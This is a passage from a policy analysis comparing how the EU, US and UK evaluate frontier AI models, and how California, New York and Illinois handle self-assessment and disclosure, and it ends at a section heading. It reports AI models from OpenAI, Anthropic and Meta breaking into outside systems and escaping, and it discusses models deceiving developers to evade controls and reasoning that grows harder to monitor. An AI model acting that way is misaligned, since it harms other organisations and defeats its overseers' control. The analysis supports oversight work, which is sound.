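The EU AI Office has had trouble hiring. In autumn 2025 it had just over 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year to reach 160, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Virkkunen's figure for 2026 suggests that it missed that target. Even 160 may be too few. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 staff.

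Pay is one obstacle to hiring. The office advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. The Commission's pay scales leave little room to offer more. Recruitment takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must also be EU citizens, and the office faces political pressure to balance nationalities, although there is probably no formal rule. These restrictions shrink an already small pool of specialists, since many European AI researchers work in London or the United States. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty in autumn 2025. The office has since filled it, according to Mätzler.

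Contractors are meant to supply some of what the staff cannot. In 2025 the Commission announced a tender worth €9.08 million for technical help with monitoring compliance and assessing risks, in six parts, or lots. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* lists them:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- offensive hacking
- loss of control over AI
- harmful manipulation
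- sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI
- software and infrastructure for testing AI agents on many benchmarks

For each of the five risks, the contractor would hold workshops to model how the harm could happen, develop evaluation tools, write a standard procedure and reporting template, and keep monitoring the risk. The tender thus pays for tests and for some of the missing work of linking test scores to harm. Divided equally, the money would give each lot about €1.5 million, which is small for the task and a small fraction of the cost of training one model at the EU's compute threshold. Using contractors also raises a problem of independence, because many of the organisations that know how to test frontier models also work for the companies that make them.

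The AI Office can therefore demand more information than it can examine. Forty people could read a developer's test reports closely and question the weak ones, but they could not repeat every important test on every new model. For most models, the office will depend on the developer's own evidence, including reports made under the EU's code of practice.

### The American order and its classified benchmark

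No federal law in the United States requires developers to submit their models for testing. President Donald Trump set up a voluntary procedure on 2 June 2026 through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The procedure covers only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside it unless the model was also good at hacking.

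The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced cyber capabilities and to choose the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, and CISA helps to protect civilian ones. The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other security and technology officials.

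A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", selected organisations that receive the model early to strengthen their defences. For example, if a company planned to give a new model to banks and power companies on 1 October, agencies could test it from 1 September, and the public might get it weeks after the partners do. The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

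The government cannot run its benchmark on an unreleased model unless the developer provides access, so a company that does not take part can keep the government from learning how capable its model is until release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns that the criteria may be too narrow, or the review too short, to find the risks. It adds that the order provides no new money, so it is unclear how some of the order's tasks will be funded.

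Testing in the US is voluntary, but developers still have reasons to cooperate. They may want government contracts or help finding security flaws, and they know the administration can use other powers, as it did when it required Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5.

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework for this procedure was finished, but declined to publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework is not classified, although the benchmark and the threshold are. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but the White House would not say who had seen the final version or when companies would start to use it.

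Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under freedom of information law and sued to get it. In September the government released 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. Developers other than the three that reviewed the draft may therefore not know how the procedure works, and outside researchers cannot check whether the benchmark measures anything close to a real attack.

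### A small testing centre under the White House

Until the order, the main public evaluator in the United States was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency within the Commerce Department. In autumn 2026 the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has no authority to demand a model, approve one or stop a release. It gets access through agreements with developers. The earliest, with OpenAI and Anthropic, covered major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not require public reporting or include other frontier developers.

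The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At the pay leading AI companies offer, that would cover perhaps ten technical employees, too few for a strong industrial research team. The government also tests AI through the NSA, which has its own specialists and a largely secret budget, but the NSA's work under the order covers only hacking. The centre is the public evaluator for other dangers.

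Its leadership has been unstable too. The centre hired a director in April 2026, and the government fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress unwelcome findings, while supporters expect the move to bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

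The critics' concern has some basis. Senator Wyden's office (2026) complained in a letter that in August the Commerce Department removed explicit bans on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, which covers NIST. The change removes a written rule that a scientist under pressure could have cited, though it is not evidence that anyone has altered a test result.

Executive Order 14409 does not name the centre. The lead agencies must consult several officials on the overall design, including the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director. The NSA's director consults a shorter list before deciding that a model is covered, and NIST is not on it. The centre has the most public experience of evaluating frontier models but no guaranteed part in that decision.

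### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026, about a week after Trump signed the order, news organisations reported that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. The centre had published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, as recently as 1 May. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a dispute in Washington over who should assess leading models.

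Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Kratsios and Cairncross dated 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He asked the administration to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that published findings help other researchers and companies build better tests. He also pointed out that the centre's reports had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. Budd did not oppose the classified benchmark, and he accepted that the NSA's expertise was needed and that foreign governments might steal American technology or tamper with models.

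There are strong reasons to keep the test material secret. A realistic hacking benchmark might include unrepaired software flaws, or techniques that the NSA has seen foreign intelligence services use. Publishing the benchmark would reveal both to attackers. The questions could also end up in models' training data, which would inflate the models' scores. Detailed results are sensitive too. If a report showed that one model was unusually good at attacking power stations, a criminal group could choose that model. Governments already restrict technical information about other products with civilian and military uses, such as sensors and lasers.

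These arguments do not justify withholding everything. A government can describe how many tasks a test contains, what kinds of tools the model had and how the testers checked its answers without revealing any software flaws. Whether to disclose the threshold is harder to decide, because developers who knew it could prepare for it, but could also train or present a model so that it fell just below. There is the least reason to keep the framework secret, because it describes a procedure and the government has not classified it.

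Secrecy also removes a way of finding mistakes. Other researchers showed that an early test had badly understated GPT-4 Turbo's hacking ability, which they could not have done if the test had been secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and judge whether a model meets it, with no outside expert able to catch an error. The federation proposes that research centres with security clearances check the benchmark. This would answer much of the criticism without publication, but the public and other governments would still have no results to read.

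The centre has only partly resumed publishing. On 24 November 2026 it released a draft guide to uplift studies, which measure how much AI improves people's performance, and invited comments until 22 February. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns methods, not the results of any particular model. There is no sign yet that the centre has resumed publishing evaluations of named frontier models.

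### The UK's institute and its access by agreement

The British government created what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, within its science and technology department. The institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, tries to defeat their safeguards and does research on both. It has no regulatory power, so it cannot require a developer to provide a model, answer a question or delay a release, and a developer that ignores its findings breaks no law.

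The UK's AI Security Institute began with £100 million, more than twice the EU AI Office's €46.5 million, according to figures that Transformer cites. If the American centre's $10 million is about an eighth of the institute's annual budget, the institute now receives roughly $80 million a year. In August 2025 it had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical. It can pay more than normal civil service rates and, for many technical jobs, hire people of nearly any nationality. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, credits its structure with keeping it clear of much of the usual government bureaucracy. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

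Developers give the institute access under voluntary agreements, often before a model's release. Because the institute cannot fine them, companies may be more willing to show it an unfinished model or explain a failed safeguard. By contrast, a developer that gives the AI Office an incomplete or misleading answer can be fined 3% of its turnover, so its lawyers will probably draft the reply.

But the developer also decides which version of the model the institute sees, how long the testers have and whether they can work without the usual filters. If it expects a bad result, it can offer less time or none. The institute needs the companies' goodwill to do its job, which could make it cautious about publishing criticism. Its tests can still be good. Its 90 technical staff can do work that the AI Office would have to give to contractors. It also covers more risks than the American order, because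 it tests for the concerns of several governments, including biological weapons and loss of control.

In 2024 the institute and its American counterpart also published joint results from their tests of a Claude model before its launch. The institute has continued to publish its work, while the American centre has become less open about its own. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the institute issued technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models. Officials elsewhere can use such guidance, including those in Brussels who have the power to act on it.

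For more than two years, the UK has been discussing a law that would give it similar powers. In July 2024 the government promised to seek legislation placing requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but it has not passed any. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Existing British regulators can act on particular uses of AI, such as in medicine, finance or online services, but none has a general power to make a frontier developer submit its model for testing.

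### The three systems compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026, except where it gives an earlier date.

| | EU: AI Office | US: NSA process and CAISSI | UK: AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal power** | Can demand documents, model access and corrective measures; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No power to require testing or block a release under the order | None |
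| **Staff** | Over 140, with about 40 on AI safety | CAISSI is small and has no permanent director; NSA testing staff unknown | About 250, with about 90 technical (August 2025) |
| **Budget** | €46.5 million (2025 comparison); tender of €9.08 million for outside help | $10 million a year for CAISSI; no new money in the order | Roughly $80 million a year |
| **Access to models** | Compulsory on request, with limits still in dispute | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Voluntary, by agreement with each developer |
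| **Publication** | Has announced its requests but not the developers' answers | Benchmark and threshold classified, framework unpublished; CAISSI has resumed with draft guidance on methods | Publishes research, guidance and some test results |

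## The case for self-assessment by developers, checked through disclosure

Regulators have few testers and, outside the EU, little power to demand access, so one response to the evaluation gap is to leave most testing to developers. Each company assesses its own models, publishes the policy it follows, reports its results and serious incidents, and risks a fine if it breaks that policy. The EU's rules for general-purpose models largely work this way, as do the first American state laws on frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, called this principle "trust but verify".

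Supporters' first argument is that developers are in the best position to draw out a model's full ability. A developer has the model from the first day of training, along with the full logs, a version without filters and enough computing power to run a test thousands of times. The AI Office and the American agencies have neither the staff nor the time to match this.

Supporters also argue that the assessment methods are too new to write into law. Suppose that in 2024 legislators had banned any model that solved more than half of the Cybench hacking exercises. As models improved, the ban would have covered more of them, regardless of their safeguards, and legislators would have had to repeal it or pick another threshold with no better basis. Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology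 that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* adds that timely disclosures give the state the data it needs while leaving companies room to experiment.

A published policy can also become a legal obligation. In California, a large developer that fails to follow its own policy faces a civil penalty. Outsiders can also compare developers' policies, and if one developer already pays independent experts to test its models, its competitors can hardly claim that this is impractical.

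### What the EU code requires

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is the most detailed version of this approach. It is for developers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show the AI Office in some other way that it meets the AI Act. A signatory first writes a safety framework and sends it to the office. For each model, it then goes through these steps:

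1. **Identify the risks.** Every signatory must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks that its model could pose, and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm.
2. **Analyse them.** The developer tests the model, gathers evidence from elsewhere, such as past incidents, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is.
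3. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** The developer compares the results with risk tiers that it defined in advance, leaving a safety margin for error. If the risk is too high, it has to add protections, or else restrict, delay or withdraw the model.
4. **Protect the model.** This covers safeguards against misuse and security against theft of the weights.
5. **Report to the AI Office.** By the time of release, the developer normally submits a model report with its test results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.
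6. **Keep watching.** After release the developer monitors the model and reports serious incidents. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

The code also requires developers to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

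For hacking, a developer might define a tier as "can break into a small company's network without human help". In its model report, it would then have to explain why the model falls short of that tier or, if the model reaches it, why the filters and account checks are enough. The developer writes the tier, chooses the test and judges the result. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the developer also decides when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment. The AI Office can question all these choices and, if the answers are insufficient, run its own tests.

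### Three state laws built on one template

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), takes the same approach with less detail. A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including its capability thresholds, its protections, its use of outside assessors and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The law does not set these thresholds. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the public can at least see when it weakens a commitment.

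When it releases a model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe the kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

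New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the act's requirements for frameworks and release reports are identical to California's. Illinois followed in July, and a version of its bill from the Illinois General Assembly repeats much of California's list of topics almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country.

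The laws differ mainly in how fast developers must report incidents and whether an outsider has to check their compliance.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starts** | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| **Incident report** | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining or reasonably believing that an incident occurred | Within 72 hours |
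| **Imminent risk of death or serious injury** | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| **Who receives incident reports** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| **Summaries of risk from internal use** | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months | Regularly |
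| **Outside review** | Developer describes any use of outside assessors | Same as California | Annual independent audit |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Yes | Not in the final act | Yes |

New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines or reasonably believes that an incident occurred, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk. A company that discovers an incident on 1 March would have until about 4 March in New York but until 16 March in California. The new office in New York can also write rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's legislators considered letting the attorney general update the law's definitions but dropped the idea, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, so the Legislature must make any change.

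New York's legislators dropped an audit requirement along with the whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that this makes Illinois the first state to require an annual independent audit. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law. A developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework, so the audit's value depends on what developers commit to in their frameworks.

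### Grading the promises

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded those promises in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They assessed the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. For each of the 780 scores, they quoted the relevant passage and explained their reasoning so that others could check the judgement.

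Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between these combined best practices and the median company was widest in governance, such as who decides and who can object, at 75% versus 20%. In risk analysis, even the combined best practices scored only 39%.

These numbers weaken the argument that the science is too young. At least one company already makes each of the commitments behind the 54%, so immature methods cannot explain why the median company is so far below it. Naming an executive responsible for risk, for example, requires no new science, yet the median score for it was zero. Seven of the 12 companies also scored zero on internal audit. The argument is stronger for risk analysis, where no company has good answers for others to copy. All 12 scored below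 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for risks nobody had yet listed.

The study graded only documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The scores reflect whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is, and they involve subjective judgement. The team works at SaferAI, which promotes better AI risk management, and one member, Siméon Campos, also led the work on the framework the criteria came from. A team with different priorities might have scored the companies differently. The grades also predate the state laws' main effects, so they don't show whether legal duties lead companies to write better frameworks.

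Legal duties could make the frameworks vaguer. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Under SB 53, a company that promises to pause training when a model reaches a certain capability risks a penalty if it carries on, while one that promises only to consider pausing can comply by discussing it. Enforcing companies' own promises therefore gives them a reason to word those promises cautiously, unless somebody else sets minimum requirements.

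The penalties are also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for large developers. New York's maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. In the EU, a company with revenue of €500 million could face a fine of €15 million. A developer that expects to earn hundreds of millions from a new model would not delay it to avoid a $1 million penalty, but it might delay it to avoid the publicity.

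### California's first year

SB 53's supporters intended it partly to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, presents the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma. Developers show how they manage risk, government bodies check their claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better laws. After a year in which models broke into outside systems, the report concludes that the law is a critical first step but should not be the last.

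Singer and colleagues recommend that California build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also identify choices that will shape the system for years, such as which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and which incident reports to examine first. Several contributors have since joined organizations the report advises or discusses. One now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. These moves show how few experts are independent of both the government and the developers, but they don't discredit the recommendations, two of which would increase scrutiny of developers.

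The public has little official data for judging the first year. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish annual anonymised summaries until 2027.

The best-known incident did not produce a mandatory report at all. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports. The law's definition of a critical safety incident explains why. It covers four situations:

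- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning dozens of casualties or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk

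Nobody died or was injured in the attack, and there was no sign of damage on the scale of $1 billion. Only the last of the four definitions came close to applying, and a developer could dispute both the deception and the increase in risk. A break-in at another company is a warning that something worse could happen, but the other three definitions require the harm to have happened already.

OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes days later. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked for a stronger law in August. The company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but probably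 not a model that escaped onto the internet and was caught before it took anything, which is the kind of near miss that aviation investigators learn from.

California had other ways to respond. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that he sued the company in November, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the attack. A subpoena can produce far more detail than a published summary, but the state has to know about an incident before it can issue one.

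Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had predicted this kind of dependence in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It argued that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In practice, the "trust but verify" approach has so far relied more on trusting developers than on checking their claims.

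### How much testing a regulator may demand

The AI Office has stronger powers to verify, but it cannot demand every test that might be useful. Under the EU principle of proportionality, a public authority may not impose a greater burden than its purpose justifies. Eleven researchers from the AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre applied the principle to AI evaluations in the journal Science, writing in a personal capacity. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) summarises their method, which has three steps:

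1. **Suitability:** does the evaluation provide enough information about a specific risk?
2. **Necessity:** is there a less intrusive or less costly evaluation that provides comparable information?
3. **Balancing:** is the information worth the burden?

Suppose the AI Office wants to know whether a model could break into a company's network. A set of short hacking exercises takes two days, but if every recent model solves nearly all of them, the office learns little about this one, and the exercises fail on suitability. A simulated company network takes three weeks and is much more informative. The office could run this simulation through the developer's programming interface, or also ask for the weights so that testers can remove the model's refusals. If the developer can supply a version without refusals through the interface, and this works equally well, the demand for the weights fails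 on necessity. In the last step, three weeks of work may be reasonable for a model with millions of users and strong hacking skills, but excessive for a minor update to a weak one.

The method supports self-assessment because it gives developers a principled reason to refuse wasteful tests. It also gives the regulator a reason to reject a cheap test that provides no information. Informational value is hard to compare, however, because there is no agreed unit for it. The researchers recommend that people who design evaluations document how effective and how burdensome each one is compared with the alternatives. Until they do, developers have an advantage in disputes, because they can calculate the cost of a test to the euro while the AI Office has to argue for its benefits in general terms.

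### When each company keeps its own score

Self-assessment is supposed to let outsiders compare companies, but companies define their own terms. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's published report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task during capability tests, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task but declined.

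How a company counts refusals can change a model's score a great deal. Suppose a model attempts 100 hacking tasks, solves 50, fails 30 and refuses 20. Under OpenAI's method, which counts refusals as successes, it scores 70%. A company that counted refusals as failures would report 50%, and one that left them out would report 62.5%, or 50 out of 80. Three companies could publish different scores for identical behaviour, and one might place the model in a lower risk tier as a result.

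OpenAI's choice is the cautious one, and Martino Lena considers it defensible. She objects that companies present such choices as technical details when they are judgements about which mistake is worse. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life where developers make these judgements. Developers would have to explain each choice in the same place and format, but could still choose as they liked.

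Disclosure is a good answer where companies count results inconsistently. If every company published the number of tasks solved, failed and refused, anyone could work out all three scores. The AI Office can already demand the underlying records, while California receives only summaries of developers' assessments of internal use. New York's new office could use its rule-making power to require a common format.

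A common format would help less with decisions that involve no score. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released Astra because it regarded the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Another company might have held the model back on the same evidence. Disclosure lets outsiders see and criticise OpenAI's decision, but a regulator that wants to overrule it needs its own standard for how much monitoring is enough.

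### Models that never leave the company

The other main objection is that developers may use their most capable models internally for months without releasing them. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often give researchers "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and that an internal model may also be able to read the company's private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, which a customer's chatbot cannot do. They also note that there are no outside users to notice problems or independent researchers to publish them.

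The duties are poorly suited to models used only inside a company. California requires a developer to publish a risk report when it releases a model to others, but not when it keeps the model in-house. The safety framework must cover models that the company uses "extensively" internally, a term the law does not define. If 30 engineers give a model access to the company's servers for a month, the developer decides whether that counts as extensive use. New York's law has the same gap, although it at least requires companies to register, so the state knows which ones to watch.

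In the EU, the detailed model report is also due when a company places a model on the market, so for a model used only inside the company, the AI Office relies mainly on the company's general framework. Kwon and Casper find that the AI Act could reach internal use through its rules on systems a company puts into service for itself, but the boundary between such use and exempt research is untested. The code's duty to report serious incidents does apply throughout a model's life.

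Internal models also change more continuously than products. A company may retrain one on Monday, connect it to a new database on Wednesday and let it direct other models by Friday, all without releasing a new version that would trigger an assessment. A quarterly summary might not describe these changes until three months later.

Supporters of disclosure can answer that these are drafting problems. All three states already require summaries of the risks of internal use, and legislators could define "extensively" by the number of users or the powers a model receives. They could also require a fresh assessment whenever a model gains a significant new power, such as starting its own training runs. These changes would close much of the gap for honest companies, but they would not help a regulator discover a model that a company left out of its summaries. The regulator would need inspections or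 an employee willing to report the omission, and New York's act does not protect such an employee.

California may move beyond self-assessment. On 18 November 2026, less than 14 months after SB 53 became law, the state published recommendations for its next laws. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline standards instead of leaving them to companies, and independent testing should cover training and development as well as release. Developers would still assess their own models, but they would also have to prepare verified plans for shutting them down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency.

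## The case for a stronger government evaluator

California's recommendations call for independent testing. The government could do this itself, with far more experts than it employs now. Most of the detailed proposals concern the small American centre and use its former name, CAISI.

One argument for a stronger government evaluator is that some tests require secret knowledge. Testers need to know how capable a foreign intelligence service is to judge how it might misuse a model, and only another government is likely to know that. Some tests also need material that no government would give a company, and the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* gives the example of nuclear weapons design.

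A government evaluator also has no product to sell, whereas company testers who find a serious problem a week before launch have to persuade their own employer to give up income. ABC News compares the government's role to that of the federal highway safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards for the industry.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, adds that officials without their own experts can't judge what companies tell them. Developers keep much of what they know secret because of competition, and policymakers get few detailed briefings. The early result for GPT-4 Turbo's hacking ability was far too low. An official without technical expertise would have had no reason to doubt it, but someone who had built such tests would have asked what tools the model had.

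IFP's main example is from spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a jump in hacking ability. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. CISA, the cybersecurity agency, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. A larger testing centre might have warned of the jump earlier, but more testers would not have given CISA access to the model.

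### What $84 million would pay for

IFP estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asks of it. A limited version would cost $26 million. To get these figures, IFP spoke to people at leading evaluation organisations, compared staffing at similar institutions and priced every post at the same rate. It took a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover NIST's other running costs, which gives about $350,000 per post. It then added 10% for further overheads, and on that subtotal another 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing:

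total = staff costs × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08)

A total of $84 million therefore implies staff costs of about $65 million, or roughly 185 posts.

| Item in the full version | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | 3.5 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | 24.6 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | 10.2 |
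| Leadership, operations and support staff | about 12.7 |
| Further overheads | about 6.5 |
| Contracts and grants | about 7.1 |
| Computing | about 5.7 |
| **Total** | **84** |

IFP gives the figures in the first four rows. The others follow from the total and the percentages, assuming the first four are staff costs.

More than three-quarters of the money goes on staff, so the estimate depends heavily on the flat rate. IFP acknowledges that this rate is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. The computing budget looks small. IFP says that testers have to try many set-ups to find a model's highest ability, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a problem or guessed until something worked. A developer might supply the computing for tests of its own model, but then the company could limit how thoroughly the government tested it.

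Under the same assumptions, the limited version would have about 57 positions. It could run basic tests for the gravest risks, including weapons and hacking, and write baseline standards, but would have little time to work with industry or foreign partners. The administration's 2027 budget request of $27 million is close to this version. It includes an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. Officials prepared the request before the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5.

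The British institute spends roughly $80 million a year, which supports the estimate for the full version. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as the UK does. That comparison proves little, because the number of models to test doesn't grow with the national budget.

### How long a test lasts

Developing evaluations and standards is the largest item in IFP's budget, at about 70 posts. IFP expects most of this work to come early, because the tests "can run for many years before needing major updates". The staff could then move to other jobs, such as running the tests.

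A set of tests that costs $24.6 million to build costs about $4.9 million per year of use if it lasts five years, and the full $24.6 million if it lasts only one. The full budget could still pay for rebuilding the tests every year, because it includes the development money each year. But the 70 people would never be free for other work, so the centre would have to hire more staff or do less testing than IFP expects.

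Public benchmarks have often stopped being useful much faster than IFP assumes. Questions in classified tests are less likely to end up in training data, but models can still improve until they all pass.

A secure laboratory, the software that runs an AI agent and the records of earlier models' performance would all remain useful for later tests. A test of one fixed danger, such as whether a model can guide a novice through a particular laboratory procedure, can also keep some value after models start to pass it. A pass still shows that the danger is present, although it no longer shows which of two models is more dangerous. But testers would need new tools and prompts for each generation of models, or they would underestimate what the models could do. IFP's assumption is therefore more plausible for the questions in a test than for the work of getting a model to answer them as well as it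 can.

### A secure site and a line to the president

The Federation of American Scientists' design, called CAISI+, would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. It would have 80 to 150 technical staff. Its main physical difference from IFP's plan is a highly secure computing site.

The site is meant for tests that require a model's weights. Staff who hold the weights can examine the model's internal workings, but they also become a target for foreign spies. The federation therefore wants the core of the site to be disconnected from outside networks and able to withstand attacks by hostile states. It would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its large models in 2024. Less sensitive tests could run at the Energy Department's laboratories.

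This plan is slow because it requires new security research and a year or more of preparation before construction can begin. The federation hoped for full capacity by early 2027, which the centre can't achieve on the $10 million a year it still receives from Congress. Until a site exists, the government can test models through the developers' own systems but can't safely hold the weights of the most dangerous ones.

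The federation would also make the centre's director the principal adviser on AI risk to the president and the National Security Council. The director could put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior security officials. IFP concentrates on money and staff, while this proposal also aims to ensure that people in power hear the results.

### The $20 million ceiling

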